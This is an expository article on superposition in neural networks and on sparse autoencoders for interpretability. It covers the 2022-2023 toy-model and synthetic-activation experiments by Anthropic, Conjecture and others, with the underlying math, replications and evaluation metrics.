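# The synthetic-data experiments behind sparse autoencoder interpretability, 2022 to 2023

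## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to split the internal activity of a larger network into parts that a person can interpret. It became a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, after experiments in 2022 and 2023. In September 2022, the AI company Anthropic showed that small networks can store more properties of their input than they have dimensions. That December, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, made artificial data by combining components they had chosen and found that a simple sparse autoencoder recovered those components. Other researchers repeated the result in 2023, and two teams then applied the method to language models, where nobody knows the components in advance.

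Safety was part of the motive. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argued in Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that being able to list everything a model represents would be a large step towards showing that it lacks certain kinds of mechanisms, such as those for deliberate deception.

### Activation vectors, neurons and features

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, with one number for each unit, or neuron. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers for every word or word fragment it processes. One can picture each vector as an arrow in a 512-dimensional activation space.

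Neural networks would be easier to interpret if each neuron responded to only one property of the input, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some neurons in image classifiers do, and researchers call them monosemantic. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues reported that monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

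If neurons are the wrong unit, the usual replacement is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of the term. The first, any function of the input, would include an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car" as readily as "cat". The second, properties that humans understand, would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model might use but no human has yet noticed. They settled loosely on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular.

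The experiments of 2022 and 2023 rested on the assumption that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, with a strength that varies from input to input. If "outdoors" has direction g₁ and "dog" has direction g₂, a photograph of a dog in a park might produce the activation vector 0.4g₁ + 0.9g₂. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The assumption concerns only the step from feature strengths to activation vector. Determining whether a photograph contains a dog can still take many layers of non-linear computation.

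A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the use of these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. It causes interference between features. For example, if two features' directions are 80 degrees apart and only the first is active, at strength 1, a readout along the second direction still registers about 0.17, the cosine of 80 degrees. If features are sparse, so that only a few are active on any one input, these false signals seldom add up, and a network can tolerate them or filter them out. Superposition would also explain why polysemantic neurons exist, because a network with more features than neurons cannot give every feature its own neuron.

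Superposition also defeats some standard tools for finding structure in data. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. In d dimensions it can find at most d directions. For example, suppose three features in a plane point 120 degrees apart, are equally common and equally strong, and are active only one at a time. Principal component analysis can return at most two axes, and because the data vary equally in every direction, any perpendicular pair fits equally well, so the axes it returns may not match any of the three features. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from December 2022, gave this limit on the number of directions as the practical reason to look for a different kind of method.

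### The sparse coding problem

The task has an old mathematical form. Assume that every activation vector x is a sum

x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ

in which n may exceed the number of dimensions and only a few of the coefficients aᵢ differ from zero. Given a large collection of vectors x and nothing else, find both the directions gᵢ, which are the same for the whole collection, and the coefficients aᵢ, which change from vector to vector. Neuroscientists call this sparse coding and computer scientists call it dictionary learning. It is harder than the related problem of compressed sensing, in which the directions are known and only the coefficients are missing.

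The problem may have a definite answer only because the features are sparse. With more directions than dimensions, a single vector has infinitely many decompositions, even if the directions are known. In the earlier example of three features in the plane, if only one feature is active at a time, all the data lie on three rays from the origin, and each ray gives the direction of one feature. If all three were usually active together, the data would form a cloud with no distinct rays. Even with sparse features, the numbering of the features is arbitrary, and so is their length, because doubling gᵢ and halving aᵢ leaves their product unchanged. The usual convention gives every direction length 1.

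All of this assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. That assumption may not be enough, because Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with too few units blends correlated features even when the assumption holds.

### A generic sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The sparse autoencoders in these experiments have one hidden layer, usually wider than the input, and differ only in details from the following pattern:

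c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dc

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result c is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each hidden unit, or latent. A negative bias keeps weak interference from activating a latent, because it pushes small false signals below zero and ReLU then removes them.

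The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the input. Each column of the matrix D is a direction of length 1, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these columns weighted by the entries of c. The columns form the dictionary, and each one is a candidate feature. In the notation of the sparse coding problem, the columns of D are guesses at the gᵢ and the entries of c are guesses at the aᵢ.

Training adjusts W, b and D to make the loss L small over millions of activation vectors, without labels. The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the reconstruction is from the original vector. The L1 penalty ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations, and α sets its weight. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) noted in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that, without the rule that columns have length 1, the network could reduce the penalty by enlarging the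 dictionary vectors and shrinking the coefficients to match.

A small example shows why the L1 penalty favours the true direction. Let the true feature g be the unit vector (1, 0), active at strength 1. A dictionary that contains g reconstructs the input with a single coefficient of 1, so the penalty, before multiplying by the weight α, is 1. A second dictionary lacks g but contains two unit vectors at plus and minus 60 degrees from it, (½, √3/2) and (½, −√3/2). These sum to (1, 0), so this dictionary also reconstructs the input perfectly, but it needs two coefficients of 1 and the penalty is 2. The squared error is zero for both dictionaries, so they differ only in the penalty. No dictionary of unit vectors with non-negative coefficients can reconstruct the input exactly with a penalty below 1, because a path made of straight pieces is never shorter than the straight line between its ends.

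The penalty's pull towards the true directions weakens as the latents approach them. Two latents at plus and minus θ degrees from a feature give a penalty of 1/cos θ, which is 2 at 60 degrees but only about 1.015 at 10 degrees. This example also has only one active feature. When two perpendicular features are both active at strength 1, separate latents give a penalty of 2, while a single latent along the diagonal between them gives √2, or about 1.41. The penalty alone would therefore encourage a latent for every common combination. The limited size of the dictionary works against this, because 512 features form 130,816 pairs, and if features fire rarely and more or less independently, a latent for one feature is useful far more often than a latent for one pair. The penalty also has a known bias towards coefficients that are too small. The argument therefore makes it plausible, but far from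 guaranteed, that training will find the true directions.

### Dictionary learning before 2022

Sparse coding came from vision research. Cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to small, oriented patches of light and dark at a particular scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) trained an algorithm to describe photographs of natural scenes with few active elements at a time, and the elements it learned resembled the responses of these cells. Principal component analysis had failed to produce a full set of cell-like patterns, as Olshausen and Field (1996) illustrated with small image patches in another paper that year. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) then studied the case relevant to superposition, in which the code has more elements than the input has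 dimensions, so the elements overlap.

Two decades later, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied the method to language in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They argued that an ambiguous word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with weights that follow how often each sense occurs. "Tie", for example, can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. To find the parts of these sums, they ran sparse coding over the whole vocabulary, allowing each word only a few non-zero coefficients, and obtained about 2,000 "atoms of discourse". A clothing atom would link one sense of "tie" to "shoe" and "jacket".

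They also devised a test with a known answer. They merged random pairs of words into single invented words throughout the text, then compared each invented word's vector with the weighted sum that their theory predicts. With 1,000 pairs and GloVe, a common type of word vector, the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.91; with 30,000 pairs it was 0.77. This is good evidence that a word's meanings add together in its vector, but it does not test whether sparse coding recovers the right meanings from that vector.

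Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, moved from word vectors to the activations of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of the language model BERT, with non-negative coefficients and more directions than dimensions. To interpret a direction, they read the 1,000 words that activated it most strongly, each in context. One direction responded to "left" as a verb of departure, another to runs of adjectives, and a third to converted measurements such as "56 inches (140 cm)". They tested the first direction on a corpus in which people had marked parts of speech. A classifier given only the strength of this direction at layer 4 separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a balance of false alarms and misses) of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT specially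 trained for such tagging. For most of the dictionary, though, the evidence was that the examples looked coherent to a reader, which does not prove that BERT itself uses the direction as a unit.

Both teams used algorithms that search for coefficients by repeated approximation. An autoencoder produces them in a single pass through its encoder, which takes much less computation when there are billions of vectors. *xSense* (2018) had already applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors.

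At the start of 2022, as far as Elhage and colleagues knew, nobody had unambiguously demonstrated that neural networks use superposition, and without it there was little reason to look for more features than dimensions. Nor had anyone working on language models checked that a method efficient enough to use on them finds the right directions. Efficiency mattered because of the scale. Elhage and colleagues imagined a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer it describes. A textbook by Wright and Ma contained a proof that minimising an L1 penalty can recover true components, but the researchers at Conjecture still thought that a trained autoencoder might settle on directions that reconstruct the data well but have little to do with the ones that generated it.

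### Toy superposition models and synthetic activations

Anthropic used artificial data to demonstrate superposition, and Conjecture used it to check whether sparse autoencoders could recover known features. Readers often confuse the two experiments because both start from sparse, invented features, both train a small network to reconstruct its input, and both are called "toy models".

In a toy superposition model like the one Elhage and colleagues built, the network's input is the list of feature strengths itself, for example 20 numbers, most of them zero. The network is trained to compress this list into a narrow layer of, say, 5 units and then reconstruct it. Training determines which features get a direction in that layer, and which direction each gets. The experimenter can therefore observe whether superposition arises when the design doesn't require it.

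To make synthetic activations, the experimenters at Conjecture drew directions at random, twice as many as there were dimensions, and added a few of them together at random strengths to make each vector. This built superposition into the data. The only network they trained was the sparse autoencoder. A toy superposition model compresses features into fewer dimensions, whereas the autoencoder takes the compressed vectors and maps them to a wide hidden layer, and it is never given the feature strengths. Since the experimenters knew every direction they had used to build the data, they could compare the learned dictionary with the true features. This comparison tests the method on data that satisfy the sparse coding assumption exactly, but it doesn't show whether the activations of a real network satisfy it.

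This confusion also appears in the literature. In a later revision of their paper, Elhage and colleagues credited the Conjecture researchers with extracting features from superposition "in toy models", although the data had not come from a toy model of superposition.

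## Toy Models of Superposition, September 2022

The toy superposition models that Elhage and colleagues trained are simple enough that part of the result follows from a calculation by hand.

### The inputs, the network and the loss

The experiment starts from an imaginary large network with one neuron for every feature. The toy model's input is that network's activations, a list x of n numbers that each give the strength of one feature. The researchers generated this list at random under three assumptions. First, features are sparse. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. Second, there are more useful features than neurons, since a language model could benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. Third, features differ in importance. In a network that classifies dog breeds, a floppy-ear detector may reduce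 the error a great deal, while another feature barely reduces it.

Each number xᵢ is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The researchers called the uniform distribution arbitrary. They usually gave every feature the same S. The calculations below use p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is active. In the basic runs the features are also independent of one another, a fourth assumption that the researchers dropped in a later set of runs.

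The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter list h of m numbers. It then multiplies h by the transpose of the same matrix, adds a bias to each entry and applies ReLU:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional layer. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not. Because W appears in both steps, there is no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Training minimises the loss

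L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. For comparison, the researchers trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features (n = 2) and a single number to store them in (m = 1). Suppose both features have importance 1 and each is active with probability p.

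With W = [1, 0], the network stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second. If the bias is zero, the output for the second feature is always 0 and the expected squared error is p/3, because the mean square of a uniform number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Setting the bias for the second feature to that feature's mean, p/2, reduces the error to the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

With W = [1, −1], the two features point in opposite directions, so h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right, because the false signal in the other output is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. Errors arise only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². The output for the stronger feature is then too low by the strength of the weaker one, and the output for the weaker feature is zero, so the squared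 error is twice the square of the weaker strength. The mean square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6, so the expected squared error is p²/3.

Superposition gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.031 if a feature is dropped and about 0.003 with superposition. If both features are always active (p = 1), the loss is 1/12 if one is dropped and 1/3 with superposition.

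The same reasoning applies when the features differ in importance. If the second feature has importance r, the loss is (1 + r)p²/6 with superposition and r(p/3 − p²/4) if the second feature is dropped. For r up to 1, superposition has the lower loss when p < 4r/(2 + 5r). That threshold is 4/7 at r = 1 but only 0.16 at r = 0.1, so a less important feature must be much rarer before storing it reduces the loss. By symmetry, a second feature with ten times the importance of the first gets the whole dimension unless p is below 0.16.

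Elhage and colleagues plotted this trade-off as a phase diagram, with the second feature's importance (0.1 to 10) on one axis and the density of both features (1 down to 0.01) on the other. For each point, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. For the theoretical version, they compared the exact losses of three fixed solutions, [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1]. Both diagrams contain a region where the network ignores the second feature, a region where it represents only that feature, and a region where features are sparse and it represents both in superposition. The theoretical boundaries are sharp because the best solution switches where two loss curves cross.

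Trained networks can learn weights other than the three fixed solutions. Letting the two weights grow slightly beyond 1 and −1 lowers the loss from superposition a little and moves the threshold for equal features from 4/7 (about 0.57) to about 0.58. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the expected loss exactly for the version without biases. He found that the best weights can shift smoothly as sparsity changes, which explains why the trained diagram is blurry around the point where the three regions meet.

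McGrath also found a solution that the original team had missed. When features are not very sparse and both are important, the two weights can both be close to 1/√2, so the features share one direction instead of opposing each other. Each output is then the average of the two strengths, and McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. Its expected loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as when the network drops one feature and uses the best bias. A network without biases therefore has a lower loss when it averages the two features than when it drops one, and above p = 4/7 averaging also gives a lower loss than storing them as opposites.

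### Larger networks and their geometry

The first larger runs had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The linear model always represented the five most important features at right angles and ignored the other fifteen, much as principal component analysis would. The ReLU network did the same when features were always active, but began to represent more than five as features became sparser. The less important features entered superposition first, in pairs pointing in opposite directions ("antipodal pairs"). At high sparsity, every feature was in superposition. A run with 80 features and 20 dimensions followed the same pattern.

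The reason becomes clear when the loss is split up by how many features are active at once. For inputs with exactly one active feature, at strength 1, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second measures interference. Without the ReLU, any overlap between two directions adds to the second sum, and representing more features than dimensions never lowers the total. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing, and with a small negative bias, neither do small positive ones. In a pentagon, for example, each feature overlaps with its two neighbours by cos 72°, or 0.31, which the bias reduces, and with the other two by cos 144°, or −0.81, which the ReLU removes.

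Inputs with several active features have a higher loss but are rare. If each of 20 features is active 1% of the time, inputs with exactly one active feature are about ten times as common as inputs with two or more.

To study how features were arranged, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They calculated the number of dimensions per feature by dividing 30 by the sum of the squared lengths of all the Wᵢ, which is roughly the number of features represented. As sparsity increased, this figure stayed near 1/2 over a wide range instead of falling steadily. At 1/2, the features formed antipodal pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension.

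A second measure, feature dimensionality, showed more such plateaus. It is the share of a dimension that a single feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature at right angles to all others has dimensionality 1, and a feature in an antipodal pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The measured values clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes.

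| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves to minimise their mutual repulsion. The 30-dimensional layer contains many small shapes in subspaces at right angles to one another, so features in different shapes do not interfere. Even if it were filled with the densest shape in the table, the layer would hold only 80 of the 400 features.

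Unequal features distort the shapes. With five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the directions form a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one feature rarer, its neighbours moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution became two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature left out.

Superposition also made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause large errors. In a network with superposition, an attacker can disturb one output slightly through each feature that interferes with it, and the disturbances add up. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

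### Correlated features

Real features do not occur independently. Fur, ears and eyes, for example, tend to appear together in photographs of animals. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained some networks on data in which the features in a set were always active together, each with its own random strength, and others on data in which at most one feature in a set could be active at a time.

Features that occurred together ended up at right angles when there was room, and side by side when there was less. For example, with two sets of 10 correlated features in 10 dimensions, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, even though the layer held twice as many features as dimensions. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, which lets ReLU remove the interference between them.

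When the network had too little room to represent two correlated features a and b separately, it merged them, keeping only their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discarding the difference between them. The researchers demonstrated this with three correlated pairs in two dimensions. When each pair was active less than about 5% of the time, all six features had their own directions. Between about 5% and 15% one pair had merged, and by 25% all three had. Above 50% the solution was equivalent to principal component analysis. If a layer stores only the sum of two features, no later analysis of its activations can separate them.

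### Computing with features in superposition

The ReLU output model only stores features and retrieves them, whereas a real layer also computes something new. The researchers first added a ReLU to the hidden layer, but this proved a poor test, because the networks found ways to keep their neurons in the range where ReLU has no effect. They then chose a task that requires ReLU: given feature strengths between −1 and 1, output the absolute value of each. The network was

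h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

with two separate matrices. The hidden ReLU acts on each neuron individually, so it makes sense here to ask whether a neuron is monosemantic. In the earlier model it does not, because one can rotate all the directions in W together without changing any output.

A network without superposition needs two neurons to compute the absolute value of each feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The main runs had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features without superposition. When features were active at least 30% of the time, each neuron responded to one feature. At 10% a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all were highly polysemantic. In between, the same layer contained both kinds of neuron, and the monosemantic ones mostly responded to the most important features. Elhage and colleagues concluded that networks can compute on features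 in superposition as well as store them.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes how one network limited interference between features that share a neuron, using what the paper calls asymmetric superposition. Suppose a neuron serves features A and B. A enters with weight 2 and leaves with weight ½, while B enters with weight −½ and leaves with weight 2. Both come out at the right size, but B's signal reaches A's output at a quarter of its strength, while A's signal reaches B's output at four times its strength. A second neuron then strongly suppresses B's output whenever A would disturb it, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero.

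### A limit on the number of features

A network cannot use every nearly perpendicular direction in a space to store features that it must later read back. Elhage and colleagues derived a limit from compressed sensing. To recover a list of n numbers, of which at most k are non-zero, from m measurements, m must be at least proportional to k log(n/k). In the toy model the number of active features grows with the total, so k is about pn. Substituting this gives

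m ≥ C · n · p · log(1/p)

for some constant C. At a fixed density p, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Sparsity raises the ceiling considerably: reducing p from 0.01 to 0.001 makes it almost seven times higher.

The proof assumes that the network reconstructs every sparse input accurately and that W nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Trained toy models often ignore many features, so the formula gives only an upper limit on how many features a given network will hold. The linear growth encouraged researchers who hoped to remove superposition, but the steep rise with sparsity was bad news for them because many features of language seem to be very rare.

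### Which findings should hold in real networks

Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition and a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and perhaps the link with adversarial examples. They were much less sure about the geometry and the sudden jumps features made between arrangements during training. They thought the geometric results seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

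The paper's evidence that its toy model was realistic was that the model fitted what researchers had already seen. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for instance, later layers have more polysemantic neurons. These layers also detect more specific things, such as floppy ears instead of edges, and specific things are rarer. This agrees with the toy model, in which sparser features lead to more superposition. But the observations came before the model, and nobody had measured the sparsity or importance of features in a real network. The experiments prove that ordinary training can produce superposition, but they make it only plausible that language models contain it.

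The toy results are well confirmed. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, McGrath, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI each reproduced several of the main experiments from an early draft, without the original code. Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute reproduced some of the key graphs. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student in Tübingen, reproduced the basic results and those from the runs with a ReLU on the hidden layer.

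Redwood found that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions, so thresholds such as 4/7 are specific to ReLU. Redwood's own paper, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), used a slightly different toy model and analysed superposition as a constrained optimisation problem.

### What happens with little training data

All of these networks trained on an unlimited supply of fresh random inputs. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (January 2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues examined what happens when the supply is limited. They trained the ReLU output model with two dimensions and 10,000 features, each active 0.1% of the time. They scaled every input to length 1 and varied the size of the training set.

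With few training examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors h of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was storing individual data points rather than the features that composed them. With many thousands of examples, the pattern reversed. Five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. Between these extremes, the solutions were irregular, and the error on new inputs rose before falling again, which is called double descent.

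Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, reproduced the three stages, but his networks switched to representing features at about 20,000 examples rather than 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He also found that, across networks with very different sparsities, the switch happened once the training set contained each feature roughly ten times, though this rule fitted less well in networks with more dimensions. Hobbhahn reproduced double descent with a tenth as many features, less sparsity and several other changes to the set-up.

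Henighan and colleagues called the work very preliminary and chose settings to make the effect as extreme as possible. Still, it complicates the idea of a feature. If language models memorise passages in this way, some directions in their activations represent single passages rather than general properties of text, and a method that lists every direction would return both kinds.

### Three routes out of superposition

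Elhage and colleagues describe three ways to identify features hidden by superposition: train networks that do not use superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary network after training, or combine the two.

In the toy models, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations easily removes superposition but raises the loss. The increase could be large in a language model, because superposition may let a network perform like a much bigger one. "Toy Models of Superposition" suggests a possible way around this: mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of their neurons on each input. Such a network can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, which reduces the need for superposition.

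Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) attempted this first route in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, two months after the original paper. They used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 sparse features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 dimensions, then trained a network to recover the features' original strengths. The hidden layer varied in size, reaching 1,024 neurons or more, so every feature could in principle have its own neuron. They measured a neuron's monosemanticity by dividing its response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all features, and counted it as monosemantic if the ratio exceeded 0.999.

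Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried to produce them deliberately by starting training with all biases near −1. No neuron fires at that level and the network cannot learn, so they let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested.

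The result shows that one cannot tell from a low loss whether a network's neurons are interpretable. Interpretability required more neurons than features, 16 times as many neurons as the layer had dimensions. Simple attempts to save computation by keeping most neurons inactive made the loss substantially worse. On a harder task, computing absolute values, the negative biases worked only when the learning rate was high or the biases shrank more slowly. Anthropic later stopped pursuing this approach in language models after finding that sparse activations did not prevent polysemantic neurons.

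The mixed approach would reduce superposition a little and leave the rest for later analysis. A trained network already has the level of superposition that minimises its loss, and small changes near a minimum barely raise the loss. A slight reduction should therefore do little harm to performance, though nobody knew how much it would help.

The remaining approach is to find the directions after training. This is the sparse coding problem, and work on it became the sparse autoencoder programme. Its great advantage is that researchers can apply it to an existing model without altering it, so the model's performance doesn't suffer and nobody has to train models differently. The paper calls the set of directions an overcomplete basis because there are more directions than dimensions.

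Elhage and colleagues also listed the difficulties of finding features after training. The analyst does not know how many directions to look for, whereas in a network without superposition one can count features by counting neurons. The features are also not physical parts of the network, which makes it harder to trace how one affects the next. Training can't help either, because the network's superposition is fixed before the analysis begins. For a large language model, the analysis would also take an enormous amount of computation.

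Researchers also can't check whether the features they recover from a real network are the true ones, so Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture began their December 2022 follow-up with synthetic activations.

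## Recovering planted features from synthetic activations, December 2022

The team at Conjecture published their experiment with synthetic activations early, as an interim report, and stressed that its results were preliminary.

The experiment takes little compute to repeat. A personal blog post, *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* (2024), describes training 96 autoencoders on data of the same design in two hours on a single graphics card. Conjecture's code is proprietary, but the 2023 post *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* came with public code.

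### Building the data

The team drew 512 directions independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in 256 dimensions. One way to draw such a direction is to generate 256 random numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length. These directions are the planted features g₁ to g₅₁₂, which stay fixed across the dataset. Each synthetic activation is a weighted sum of them. On average, about 5 of the 512 weights are nonzero, and each nonzero weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

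Random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, and a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine of only about 0.2, an angle of 78 degrees. When five features are active, their interference typically adds a false signal of about 0.08 to a readout along an inactive feature's direction, compared with an average strength of 0.5 for an active feature.

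Conjecture wanted the synthetic data to be closer to a real network, in which some features are much more common than others and some tend to occur together. Instead of using the simplest version, where every feature is equally common and independent of the rest, the team computed a separate probability for each feature in three steps.

First, they drew 512 numbers from a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero and a random but fixed covariance matrix, so that some of the numbers tended to be high or low together. They converted each number to its position on the standard normal distribution, a value uᵢ between 0 and 1. A draw of 0, for example, becomes 0.5, and a draw of 1.64 becomes 0.95. Second, they multiplied each uᵢ by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the feature's index i. Third, they rescaled all the probabilities so that their mean was 5/512. In symbols,

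pᵢ = s · uᵢ · λⁱ

where λ is slightly below 1 and s is the rescaling factor. Feature i is then active with probability pᵢ, which amounts to one biased coin flip per feature.

The blog post *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* gives λ as 0.99, which makes the first feature active on about 5% of inputs and the last on about 0.03%. In a batch of 256 vectors, the most common feature appears about 13 times, and the rarest appears about once every 13 batches. In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge replaced the exponential decay with a power law in *Minor sparse coding update*, so frequencies fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

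### The autoencoder and its training

The sparse autoencoder has the same encoder and decoder as the generic one described earlier. Only the loss differs, because Conjecture averaged both terms:

L = (1/d)‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J)‖c‖₁

Here d is the number of dimensions (256) and J is the number of latents in the dictionary. Multiplying the whole loss by d does not change where its minimum lies, and gives

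‖x − Dc‖² + α(d/J)‖c‖₁

With 512 latents, d/J is ½, so an L1 coefficient of 0.1 in this experiment corresponds to 0.05 in a loss without averages. Comparing coefficients across papers requires this conversion. Dividing by J also weakens the penalty as the dictionary grows, which distorted the team's comparisons between dictionary sizes.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of each vector | 256 |
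| Planted features | 512 |
| Active features per vector | 5 on average |
| Strength of an active feature | uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Latents | 512, except where the team varied the dictionary size |
| Initial decoder weights | orthogonal initialisation |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.001 |
| Batch size | 256 |

The orthogonal initialisation starts the decoder with well-spread directions. A researcher at Anthropic asked about this choice in the comments under the report, and the reply was that it had probably made training faster, though nobody had recorded this at the time.

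### Mean max cosine similarity

Because the order of the learned features is arbitrary, Conjecture matched each planted feature with whichever latent pointed most nearly the same way, and averaged the cosine similarities. This is the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS:

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, Dⱼ)

where n is the number of planted features, Dⱼ is the jth column of the dictionary, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A perfect dictionary scores 1.

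For example, three planted features might lie in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and a dictionary might have latents at 10, 115 and 180 degrees. The cosines between features and latents are as follows.

| | Latent at 10° | Latent at 115° | Latent at 180° | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature at 0° | 0.98 | −0.42 | −1.00 | 0.98 |
| Feature at 120° | −0.34 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Feature at 240° | −0.64 | −0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

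The MMCS is the mean of the last column, 0.83. Two of the features have a good match, but the third does not because the latent at 180 degrees is an equal blend of the second and third features.

A dictionary of random directions scores well above zero, because each planted feature gets to choose its best match from J candidates. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The largest of J such values is about √(2 ln J) standard deviations above the mean, so

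chance MMCS ≈ √(2 ln J / d)

For 512 latents in 256 dimensions, the formula gives 0.22, slightly above the true figure of about 0.19. The chance score rises slowly with dictionary size. Eight times as many latents bring the estimate to about 0.25, so the size of a large dictionary does not explain a high score.

*Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* reports tests of simpler methods on this kind of data. Principal component analysis had an MMCS of 0.17 to 0.18, and independent component analysis, a related method that looks for statistically independent directions, had 0.17 to 0.19. Both are at chance. K-means, which sorts the vectors into clusters and averages each cluster, reached 0.56 without correlations between features and 0.59 with them. A score of 0.6 is therefore far above chance, but k-means comes close to it without splitting vectors into parts.

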